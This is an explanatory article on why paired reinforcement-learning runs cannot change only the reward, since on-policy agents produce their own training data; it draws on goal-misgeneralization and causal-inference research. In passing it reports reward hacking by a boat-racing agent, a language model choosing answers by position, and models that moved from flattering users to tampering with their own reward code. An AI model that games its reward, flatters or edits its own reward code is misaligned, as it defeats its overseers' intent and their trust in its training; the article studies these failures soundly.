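# Why on-policy reinforcement learning cannot vary only the reward between paired training runs

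## What is the retraining test, and what does on-policy learning mean?

The retraining test is an experiment for finding out why an AI system behaves badly after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Researchers who suspect that the reward encouraged the wrong behaviour retrain the system from the same starting point with the reward they had intended, keeping everything else the same. If the bad behaviour disappears, they blame the old reward. If it comes back, the system probably learned the wrong thing from a sound reward. This reasoning works only if nothing else changes, and how far that is possible depends on where a learning system gets its data.

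### How an agent produces its own data

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* acts in an environment such as a video game. At each step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and a *reward function* chosen by the designer gives the step a numerical score. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is the record of states, actions and rewards from one episode.

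A row of five squares, an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), illustrates these terms. The episode ends when the agent steps onto either end square, and only one of them gives a reward, which is 1. Here, the squares are numbered from left to right, the reward is on square 5, and the agent starts on square 3. Its policy is to step right with probability p and left otherwise.

An agent that has learned nothing has p = 0.5. It reaches the reward half the time. Of all the decisions it makes, half fall on square 3, a quarter on square 2 and a quarter on square 4. Now suppose training has pushed p up to 0.9. The agent reaches the reward in almost 99% of episodes, and its decisions have moved too: half still fall on square 3, but 45% fall on square 4 and only 5% on square 2. (For any p, the shares are one half for square 3, p/2 for square 4 and (1 − p)/2 for square 2.)

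These shares are the agent's state distribution, the frequency with which it visits each state. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole rollout as a product:

p(rollout) = d(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here d is the probability of each starting state s₀, and T is the probability of each next state after a given action. Both belong to the environment and stay fixed during training. The policy π appears once for every action in the rollout and changes with every update to the network, so learning changes the agent's own training data. The agent with p = 0.9 gathers very little evidence about square 2, even though nobody chose to neglect that square.

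In *on-policy* learning, each update uses data that the current policy has just produced. Levine and colleagues describe the basic version as a loop. The agent runs its current policy and records a batch of rollouts. For each action, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed and subtracts a baseline, such as the average over the batch. It then adjusts the network's weights so that actions with totals above the baseline become more likely and actions with totals below it become less likely. The loop then repeats with the new policy and fresh rollouts. Murphy's table of common methods lists Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as on-policy, and the best-known experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal used PPO.

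*Off-policy* learning can use data from a different or older policy, called the *behaviour policy*. The agent typically stores its past experience in a replay buffer, so an update can use rollouts from any earlier version of the policy. An on-policy algorithm cannot simply do the same. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, old trajectories usually bias on-policy methods because they do not come solely from the policy being improved.

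*Offline* learning is off-policy learning from a fixed dataset. The agent doesn't interact with the environment while it learns, whereas an ordinary off-policy agent keeps adding new experience to its buffer.

### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

Sometimes the reward is plainly at fault. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match what the designer actually prefers. The usual example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for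 progress around it.

Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. The game score was a *proxy reward*, used in place of an *intended reward* that nobody had written down.

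An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The current policy played 256 steps in each copy of the game, PPO made three passes over that batch to update the policy, and the updated policy played the next 256 steps.

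The trained agent handled these levels well. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, dodging enemies as competently as before. It had learned something like "go right" instead of "get the coin". During training the coin was always against the end wall, so a reward for reaching the wall would have been given in the same episodes as a reward for touching the coin, and the training data were consistent with both goals.

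The agent may have learned to go right, but it may instead have learned to head for the wall. Langosco and colleagues checked by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic, the part of the PPO agent that estimates how much reward lies ahead, had learned a different stand-in. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The coin still had some effect on the agent's behavior, because the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent would have if the coin had been invisible.

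Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. The agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. The definition requires capable behavior because an agent that got stuck at the first obstacle in the new levels would also earn little reward, but nobody could tell from this that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

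The pattern has appeared in other tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for opened chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent made an effort to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar result in maze and key-and-chest games, where many agents pursued a proxy goal that was never used for training in levels where it differed from the true goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports the pattern in a language model. Every answer key in the training data was correct, but the right answer could be identified by its position, and the model learned to choose by position.

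### Sorting failures by their cause

The distinction between a wrong reward and a wrong goal is now standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both as ways a model can become misaligned, with the coin as its example of misgeneralization. In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues give a simple way to tell the two apart in games, which is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. The circling boat scores high, so the reward was misspecified, while the agent that runs past the coin scores low, so it misgeneralized.

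This works because a few lines of code define the reward in both games, and anyone can apply those lines to a new situation. It works much less well where people supply the reward. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, by Rohin Shah, who proposed the term, and his co-authors, discusses such a case. OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet the model would give advice on the best ways to rob a grocery store. This may not be misgeneralization, because the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and might have rated the robbery advice highly. Shah and his co-authors asked the people who had built InstructGPT, who guessed that some raters would have and others wouldn't. The classification then depends on a hypothetical, namely how the raters would have reacted to a polite refusal.

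Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher and the first author of the paper with Chan and Mindermann, proposed a way round this in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. He argued that when a policy misbehaves in a new environment, people want to know the cause, and a reward that nobody gave during training cannot be the cause. The possible causes are the rewards the policy did receive and its inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to generalize in one way rather than another. Ngo therefore sorts failures into those caused mainly by incorrect training rewards and those caused mainly by inductive biases. He also suggested a more exact version, which is to ask how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The rewards were to blame if correcting a few data points would have prevented it, and the biases were to blame if they were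 so strong that hardly any change to the rewards would have helped.

The retraining test turns Ngo's question into an experiment. It repeats the original run with the intended reward, keeping the same network, starting weights, environment, algorithm and number of training steps. For the boat, that means rewarding it for finishing the race quickly instead of for hitting targets. Clark and Amodei report no such run, but one would expect the circling to stop, since circling a lagoon never finishes a race. In CoinRun, the training reward was already the intended one, so retraining only repeats the experiment. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour consistently across several random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of a run. The failure therefore persists, and by this test the reward did not cause it.

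People want such a test because the two diagnoses call for different repairs. A developer who rewrites a sound reward function wastes effort and may introduce a new fault. The test also requires only a second training run and a way of counting failures. Developers don't have to judge what raters would have said in situations they never saw, or look inside the network.

Shah thinks Ngo's sorting of failures by cause improves on sorting them by score, but is hard to make precise because a failure often has no single root cause. For example, if the reward was slightly wrong in a few episodes and the agent also generalized oddly from them, it is unclear how many wrong rewards it would take for the failure to count as the reward's fault. He suggests no longer sorting arbitrary failures this way and instead discussing the quality of the feedback and the spread of the training data. Ngo partly agrees,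 calling his scheme a rough classification because rewards and biases both contribute to every action a policy takes.

Some cases involve both a faulty reward and generalization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes language models trained in environments that allowed minor exploits, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally those models went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. The flattery came from the faulty reward, and the step from flattery to tampering came from generalization.

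The retraining test can still be informative when a failure has several causes. If the failure becomes rarer without vanishing, the size of the drop gives a rough idea of how much the reward contributed. But this holds only if the reward was the one thing that differed between the runs. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which some of the coins were placed randomly. Randomizing the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. The reward function was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the change in the levels, but someone running the retraining test would have credited it to a better reward.

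Ngo's idea of correcting the rewards on a few data points makes sense for a fixed dataset, because the correction doesn't change which data points the dataset contains. A PPO agent generates its data as it trains, using a policy that the reward has already shaped. After the first few updates, two agents with different rewards will act differently and so collect different data. Researchers can give both runs the same network, levels and random seed, but they cannot also hold the data equal, because each agent produces its own.

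## How does a changed reward change the data an agent learns from?

Two lines of notation capture the on-policy loop. Let θ_k stand for the network's weights at the start of round k, and D_k for the batch of rollouts that the agent records in that round. Each round then looks like this:

D_k ~ P(· | θ_k)

θ_(k+1) = U(θ_k, D_k, R)

In the first line, the batch is drawn at random from a distribution P, which depends on the current weights. In the second line, the learning algorithm U computes new weights from the old weights, the batch and the reward function R. In CoinRun, U was three passes of PPO over the batch.

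The reward function appears only in the second line, so changing it does not affect a batch the agent has already collected. It does change the new weights, which the first line then uses to produce the next batch. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, call this a circular dependency between data and model.

Suppose two runs start with the same weights and random seed, but one uses the intended reward and the other uses the proxy. In round 0, both agents act with the same weights and random numbers, so they collect identical batches. The two updates apply different rewards to this batch and produce different weights, so in round 1 the agents follow different policies and collect different batches. From then on, the two updates differ in their starting weights and batch as well as their reward.

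The runs diverge only once a batch contains a rollout that the two reward functions score differently. If the proxy gives extra reward for a trick that an agent almost never finds early in training, the runs could stay identical for many rounds. Once a rollout contains the trick, the updates differ, and so does every batch after that.

### Three actions and one update

Suppose an episode consists of a single choice between solving the task, exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and doing nothing. The intended rewards for these actions are 1, 0 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 0.

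The agent uses a *softmax* policy. It has one adjustable number θ(a) for each action a, and it chooses a with probability e^θ(a) divided by the sum of e^θ(b) over all three actions b. All three numbers start at 0, so each action starts with probability one third.

The update is a basic policy-gradient step with the mean reward as the baseline. To keep luck out of it, the step here uses the exact average over all possible episodes instead of a sample:

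change in θ(a) = step size × π(a) × (r(a) − mean reward)

The step size of 3 and the probability of one third multiply to 1, so each number changes by its action's reward minus the mean reward.

Under the intended reward the mean is 1/3, so the numbers change by +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Under the proxy the mean is 1, and they change by 0, +1 and −1. Putting the new numbers into the softmax gives these probabilities:

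| Action | Before the update | After, intended reward | After, proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Exploit | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Do nothing | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

After one update, the agent with the proxy reward exploits the flaw about three times as often as the other agent and solves the task less than half as often, although both reward functions give 1 for solving it. A reward of 1 was only average under the proxy, so the update left the number for solving unchanged and raised the number for exploiting.

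Suppose the exploit also opens the door to a room where the two reward functions are identical. In the next 100 episodes, the agent trained on the proxy enters the room about 67 times and the other agent about 21 times. The first agent gets about three times as much practice there, so the two may well end up behaving differently in the room even though the same rewards apply to both.

A step size of 3 is large. With a step of 0.3, the agents would make about 37 and 32 visits, a much smaller gap. But the next update would start from policies that already differ, and the two rewards would continue to move them apart.

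### The one-update window

In the example, the reward was the only difference between the runs for exactly one update. Researchers can recreate this condition at any point in training by saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights), letting that policy collect one batch, and updating two copies of it on that batch, one with each reward. Both copies learn from the same states and actions, so any difference between them comes from the reward. Hu and colleagues similarly trace an agent's behaviour to individual training records one round at a time, because PPO works on a fixed batch within each round.

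If each copy collects its own batch instead, the researchers need to restore the position in the stream of random numbers as well as the weights. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) compares ways of re-running an agent from 24 saved states. Two fresh runs with the same seed agreed exactly. Five copies of a saved snapshot, each restored into a freshly seeded process, also agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states in one comparison and 20 in another. The snapshots were byte-identical, but the random-number position had not been restored. Restoring it as well removed every difference.

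A checkpoint from the middle of training also comes with a critic that has learned to predict the old reward, so the first update under a new reward uses an outdated baseline.

The window is also short, though repeated updates on the same batch can lengthen it. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports how far this can go for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains language models on their own answers. The researchers fixed the total number of updates at 4,096 and varied how often the model produced fresh answers to learn from. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 47.3% with eight rounds of fresh answers, 48.0% with four, and still 45.7% with a single round, in which all 4,096 updates used the same set of answers.

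A model can learn a lot from one batch, but after the first few hundred updates it is learning from the answers of a much older version of itself, which is off-policy learning. PPO is already slightly off-policy when it makes several passes over a batch, so its objective discourages large changes to the policy. An on-policy learner soon has to collect new data, and those data depend on the reward.

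Matching the random seeds doesn't lengthen the window either. In the three-action example, the agent could draw a number between 0 and 1, then solve the task if the number is below 0.33, exploit the flaw if it is between 0.33 and 0.67, and otherwise do nothing. After the update, the cut-offs are 0.58 and 0.79 for the agent with the intended reward, and 0.24 and 0.91 for the agent with the proxy. A draw of 0.5 now makes the first agent solve the task and the second exploit the flaw.

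The two agents act differently in about 45% of episodes, even though they receive identical random numbers. No other way of sharing the numbers would make them differ less often, because the agent with the proxy reward exploits the flaw about 45 more times in every 100 episodes.

Longer episodes make the problem worse, because if one agent finishes a level a step earlier than the other, each later random number goes to a different event in the two runs. Simulations of disease spread have the same problem. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) developed a way to keep the numbers aligned, which for some applications cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold. A similar method could give both agents the same layout in their five-hundredth level, but it could not make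 them play the level in the same way.

Matching seeds is still worthwhile because it reduces noise. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a seed that puts the agent in a difficult starting state and so affects everything it learns afterwards. If both agents start there, the bad luck largely cancels out of the comparison. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, worked out the size of the benefit. Let Y(1, s) be the outcome of a run with the change under seed s, and Y(0, s) the outcome without it. The quantity of interest is the average of Y(1, s) − Y(0, s) over all seeds, and for n pairs of runs:

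variance with shared seeds = variance with separate seeds − (2/n) × covariance of Y(1, s) and Y(0, s)

The comparison becomes more precise the more the two outcomes rise and fall together from seed to seed. Sharma tested this in a simulated economy in which a government learns its tax policy, with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds. The basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039. When Sharma paired the runs by seed, the 95% confidence interval was a fall of between 0.027 and 0.052. Treating the same runs as independent gave an inconclusive interval, from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018.

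Both calculations gave the same estimate. Each Y is the outcome of a complete training run, so it includes any effect the changed reward had through the data. Sharing seeds makes the estimate of this total effect more precise but does not remove any part of the effect.

### How an agent's habits shape the goal it learns

The difference in data matters partly because an agent often can't learn the same goal from both sets, since a policy determines which features of the environment occur together in the data. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*.

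The main example is a small maze with two goals, one green and one purple. At the start the agent receives a green or purple signal, and it has to reach the goal of the same colour. The right goal gives a reward of +1, the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always knows its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the colour until it reaches a goal.

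Once the agent has learned a shortest route to each goal, however, it no longer needs to remember the signal's colour. It always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one, so its location shows which signal it saw. A network that uses only the location therefore makes no mistakes.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and tested them in a version where a patch of ice in the middle made them slip from one route to the other. Scores rose in both versions at first, but scores on the ice fell as the agents settled on their routes. An agent that slipped from the upper route to the lower one could no longer pick the right goal, even though it had received the signal showing which goal was right and the lower route had been in the maze throughout training.

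The formal definition of policy confounding compares observing with intervening. Someone who sees the trained agent arrive at the green goal can conclude that the signal was green and the reward will be +1. If someone instead places the agent at the green goal, the signal could have been either colour, so the reward could be +1 or −1. The policy confounds the agent's state representation whenever these two predictions differ, about rewards or about what happens next.

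In CoinRun, the designers created the misleading correlation by putting every coin at the far right, whereas in the maze the agent's own actions under a good policy produced the correlation between route and colour.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) quantifies how this grows in a corridor of seven squares, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent starts on square 2 and can see where it is and whether it has the key. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without the key, and each step subtracts 0.01.

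Suau calculated how often an agent on square 6, the last one, is carrying the key. The figure is 83.2% for an agent that picks the best action 50% of the time, 93.1% at 60%, 98.2% at 70%, and 99.9% at 90%. A batch from a well-trained agent therefore contains almost no visits to square 6 without the key. A network that ignores the key and always moves right from square 6 fits that batch nearly perfectly, but it fails if the agent starts on square 6 without the key.

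Details of the algorithm affect how strongly the agent forms the habit. Suau trained some PPO agents on raw estimates of future reward and others on *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is than the critic predicted. When the agents had to leave their usual route, those trained on advantages did well and those trained on raw estimates did poorly. Advantages help because success on square 6 has little effect on training once it becomes routine. The advantage of moving right with the key falls from 0.305 for the random policy to 0.006 for the policy that is correct 90% of the time. The advantage of moving right without the key goes from −0.695 to −0.994, so the few failures in the data have a large effect.

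However, many PPO programs rescale the advantages within each batch to a standard size. In Suau's experiments, this rescaling removed the protection, which may explain why the PPO agents in the maze did so badly.

Suau and colleagues also tried DQN, an off-policy algorithm. DQN kept handling the ice when its replay buffer held the last 100,000 experiences, but its performance there declined when the buffer held only the last 10,000. By then, nearly all the experience in the smaller buffer came from recent, very similar policies. Replacing the agent's choice with a random action 20% of the time protected PPO in the maze but was not enough in a corridor task like the one with the key. All of these are toy environments built to expose the problem, and neither paper tries to measure how common it is in realistic ones. Suau and colleagues do cite earlier reports of agents that relied on a timer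 or on their own posture instead of the features that mattered.

In the retraining test, a new reward can therefore change the goal an agent learns by changing its habits. Imagine that someone attributes the failure on the ice to the penalty of 0.1 per step and retrains the agent without it. (This is a thought experiment, not one of Suau's.) The agent no longer has a reason to hurry, so it may wander between the two routes. Its location would then no longer reveal the colour, and the network would have to keep using the signal. If the failure went away, the retraining test would identify the penalty as the cause. But the penalty was a sensible part of the reward, had nothing to do with colours, and led to the failure only by making the agent's routes regular.

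### How far one update moves a policy

How much this matters in practice depends partly on how fast policies change. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this for DQN-type agents, which estimate the value of each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate (the greedy action). On Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in an average of about 9% of all states for one agent and 6% for another with a quite different design. Each of the first agent's updates used only 32 recorded steps, so most of these changes happened in states that the update had not used.

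The result surprised people in the field. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000.

Churn also alters the data enough to affect learning. The agents normally explore by occasionally acting at random, but many did fine without random actions for most of training because the constant policy changes gave them enough variety. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions and also made the agents act with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games.

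This 10% churn happened without any change to the reward, so it doesn't measure how far a changed reward moves the data. Churn continued at a similar level when the researchers also fixed the data. They attribute it mainly to noisy updates of deep networks, in which every update can affect every state. Much of it makes no difference to the score. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent had stopped improving, presumably because several actions are equally good in many situations. Still, the result shows that a small difference between two sets of weights can quickly become a difference in actions, including in states that neither agent has trained on recently.

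PPO may churn less than DQN, because its action probabilities can shift gradually, while DQN's greedy choice flips all at once. Schaul and colleagues thought this plausible, although a preliminary result hinted at high churn in some agents of PPO's general type. Tang and Berseth (2024) studied PPO directly in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* and found that churn can push the policy past the limits PPO sets on how far one round may change it. They also argue that unintended changes in the policy cause unintended changes in the value estimates, and vice versa, from one update to the next.

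An agent's data tend to change more slowly as training goes on. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses the difference between successive policies to gauge how fast the data are shifting, and describes the data late in training as nearly stationary. This slowdown doesn't make the data in two paired runs alike again, because each agent settles on its own policy and the data that policy produces.

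### Tracing the influence of a single record

A more direct approach is to change something in the training data and see how much of the effect comes through later data. Hu and colleagues avoided this step in 2025 by limiting their analysis to one round. They warned that ignoring the influence on later data could produce errors that grow exponentially over the rounds, and acknowledged that their scores did not show what would have happened without a given record.

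Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, a team that overlaps with Hu's, took up that question. They define the influence of a record as the change in the final policy's performance if the record had been missing from one update and training had then carried on, with new rollouts from the altered policy. Calculating this by retraining for every record would be far too expensive, so they derived an approximation. It follows a small shift in the weights, Δ, through the rest of training:

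Δ(t, j) = A(t, j) × Δ(t, j−1) + B(t, j) × Δ(t, 0)

Here t is the round and j is the gradient step within the round. The term with A is the *optimization effect*, which is how a shift in the weights carries over to the next step if the data stay the same. The term with B is the *sampling effect*. It multiplies Δ(t, 0), the shift at the start of the round, because those weights determine which batch the agent collects. To calculate B, Liu and colleagues combine, for each record, how much the shift changes the record's probability of appearing with how the record changes the weights once it is in the batch.

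There is no B term in the round where the record goes missing, because the agent has already collected that batch. This is the one-update window written as an equation. After that round, both terms are present and each affects the other.

Liu and colleagues also proved a bound on the sampling effect. Under certain smoothness assumptions, and with a learning rate that shrinks from round to round, the sampling effect remains a correction to the optimization effect, and for small learning rates it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

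They then tested the formula with and without the sampling term on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. Removing a single record usually changes the final policy too little to measure, so they removed random groups of 4,096 records. For each of 100 groups, they retrained the agent 32 times over two consecutive rounds, collecting new rollouts with the altered policy. They then checked how well the formula had predicted the ranking of the outcomes, where a score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no better than chance.

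| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| An older method (TracIn) that ignores both effects | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Optimization and sampling effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Adding the sampling term made practically no difference. If the influence through later data is as small as this suggests, researchers can perhaps ignore it in paired runs.

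There are three reasons not to draw that conclusion. Both versions score low, so they miss most of what decides the ranking, and two weak predictors can agree even when the part they miss is large. The test covered two rounds, so only one had changed data. The version of PPO used in the test also penalizes moving away from the previous policy, which limits how much the data can change.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite result in FrozenLake, a small grid world. They removed individual records and measured the effect with 256 retraining runs, again over two rounds. The formula's correlation with the measured effects was 0.687 with the sampling term and 0.461 without it, although the second figure is quite uncertain. The settings they list for FrozenLake include a learning rate fifty times higher than for the two robots and no penalty for moving away from the old policy. They write that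 the sampling effect need not be small in general, and that it is an open question when it becomes dominant.

The measured influence of a record can also change with the horizon. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found that some records that looked harmful over a short horizon were beneficial over a longer one, and vice versa. Comparing two rewards after a single update isolates the reward, but it could mislead in the same way, because the effect after one update may be the opposite of the effect over the full run.

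The main reason for caution is that removing a record is a much smaller change than replacing a reward function. Suppose the first batch in the three-action example consists of 99 episodes, 33 for each action, and the agent learns from the proxy reward. Deleting one of the 33 exploit episodes lowers the probability of exploiting after the update by less than one percentage point. Replacing the proxy with the intended reward lowers it by about 45 percentage points.

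Removing thousands of records at random makes the update noisier but doesn't change its average direction, because the remaining records are still a random sample of the same experience, scored by the same reward. A new reward function changes the average direction in every round in which the agent encounters something that the two functions score differently.

Liu and colleagues' filtering method gives some idea of what a systematic, repeated change can do. In each stretch of training, they discarded the worst tenth of the records that their formula had marked as harmful and trained again on the rest. In Ant, the best average score rose from 734 to 1,643. This gain combines better updates with the better data that the improved policies collected, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

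## What does the difference between two paired runs measure?

Paired runs soundly measure one thing, the effect of changing the reward. The researcher assigns the rewards, and both runs start from the same weights, levels and random numbers, so nothing about the agents can have influenced which reward each one got. If agents trained on the proxy reward fail more often on average over many seeds, the change in reward caused the extra failures.

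The name for this quantity is the *total effect*. Let Y(r) be the outcome of a run with reward r, such as the share of test episodes in which the agent exploits a flaw:

total effect = average of Y(proxy) − average of Y(intended)

In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on agents learning Connect Four. Every agent received a reward for the result of the game. Some also received a rule-based score for each move, and others received the same scores with the sign reversed. The agents started from the same weights, and nothing else in the reward changed. After 100 training steps, the agents with reversed scores had won 2.8% of their games, against 46.7% for the agents with the original scores and 57.2% for those rewarded only for the result. The agents with reversed scores did badly in all three seeds.

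So the sign of the scores matters a great deal, but the win rates don't show how. The reversed scores may have taught the agents bad moves directly, or the agents may have begun to play badly and then spent the rest of their training in lost positions, where there was little to learn. The total effect includes both.

The effect also has to be larger than chance differences between runs. In another part of the same study, adding a score for each move to a language-model player changed its win rate by between −17 and +17 percentage points across seven seeds. Researchers therefore first need pairs of runs with the same reward, to measure how much runs can differ by chance alone.

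### A mediator, not a confounder

In the usual sense, a confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. Hot weather, for example, increases both ice-cream sales and drownings, so the two rise together although neither causes the other. The changed data do not confound the comparison in this sense, because they result from the change in reward. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) reviews several definitions of the word.

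The data in paired runs have a different role. They don't influence which reward function the agent gets, because the researcher has already chosen it. The reward function influences the data, and the data influence the trained agent. That makes the data a *mediator*, a step between cause and outcome:

reward function → data → trained agent

The reward function also affects the agent by a shorter route, because it supplies the scores in every update. (The policy confounding in Suau and colleagues' maze is real confounding, because the signal determines both the agent's route and which goal pays, but it happens inside a single run.)

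Removing a confounder's influence takes bias out of the estimate, but a mediator carries part of the effect, so a researcher who removes its influence no longer measures the full effect.

The effect that passes through the training data is also hard to remove. Adjusting for this mediator, for instance by comparing only runs whose data look alike, can give a biased answer, as Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Suppose a researcher compares only agents that exploited the flaw equally often during training. Most agents with the proxy reward exploit it more often, so the ones that match are unusual. They may have had unusual starting weights, which would also affect their final behavior. The two groups would then differ in their starting weights as well as their rewards.

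The retraining test varies only the cause, and Robins and Greenland also showed that such an experiment cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one without special assumptions.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives general definitions of the two parts. One of its examples is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill could raise the risk of clots directly and lower it indirectly by preventing pregnancies, which also encourage clots. A trial that only counted clots would measure the net effect, which could be close to zero.

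To apply the definitions to training runs, let D(r) be the data that a run with reward r collects, and let Y(r, d) be the outcome when an agent learns from data d with rewards from r. An ordinary run gives Y(r, D(r)). Taking the intended reward as the starting point, and averaging over seeds, the effects of switching to the proxy are:

total effect = Y(proxy, D(proxy)) − Y(intended, D(intended))

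controlled direct effect = Y(proxy, d) − Y(intended, d)

natural direct effect = Y(proxy, D(intended)) − Y(intended, D(intended))

natural indirect effect = Y(intended, D(proxy)) − Y(intended, D(intended))

For the controlled direct effect, the researcher applies both sets of rewards to any chosen dataset d. For the natural direct effect, d is the data that the intended run would have collected. For the natural indirect effect, the researcher keeps the intended rewards and replaces the intended run's data with the proxy run's. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because no choice of data stops the rewards from acting directly.

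The natural direct effect can be zero even when the controlled direct effect is positive. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only while on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Without the drug, the patient takes no aspirin, and if aspirin stays at that level, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. But if a doctor makes the patient take aspirin whether or not they are on the drug, the drug works, so its controlled direct effect is positive.

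Pearl proved that the total effect of switching from the intended reward to the proxy always equals the natural direct effect of that switch minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse switch. In a linear system, reversing the switch only changes the sign of the indirect effect, so the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In nonlinear systems they generally do not, and there is no reason to expect them to in a neural network that learns over many rounds.

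Medical researchers have a further problem, since they would have to test the same patients both with and without treatment to measure a natural effect. Naimi et al. (2014) list this combination of two incompatible worlds among the reasons why natural effects are hard to interpret. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) holds that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone makes clear how to carry out the intervention.

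Researchers can repeat a training run exactly, record its batches and train another learner on them. That second learner doesn't collect its own data, so it isn't learning on-policy.

### Swapping the data in the second update

In the three-action example after one update, the agent with the intended reward has a 0.58 probability of solving the task, 0.21 of exploiting the flaw and 0.21 of doing nothing. The agent with the proxy reward has probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 for the same actions. Each agent's second batch contains the actions in those proportions.

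In an ordinary run, each agent learns from its own batch. In the crossed version, each agent may also learn from the other's batch, still scored with its own reward function. If d(a) is the share of action a in the batch, the update is:

change in θ(a) = 3 × d(a) × (r(a) − mean reward in the batch)

This update is the same as before whenever the agent collected the batch itself. If the agent with the proxy reward is instead given the other agent's batch, the mean proxy reward is 0.58 × 1 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.21 × 0 = 1. The number for solving stays the same, the number for exploiting rises by 0.64, and the number for doing nothing falls by 0.64. The probability of exploiting becomes 0.811, compared with 0.876 when the agent uses its own batch, two thirds of which are exploits.

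The table gives the probability of exploiting the flaw after the second update for all four combinations.

| Rewards used for learning | Data from the intended run | Data from the proxy run |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Proxy | 0.811 | 0.876 |

The retraining test would measure the total effect, which is 0.876 − 0.098 = 0.778. The direct effect is 0.713 with the intended run's data and 0.779 with the proxy run's data, which leaves an indirect effect of 0.065 in the first case and −0.001 in the second. Both splits add up to the total, and the numbers give no basis for choosing between them.

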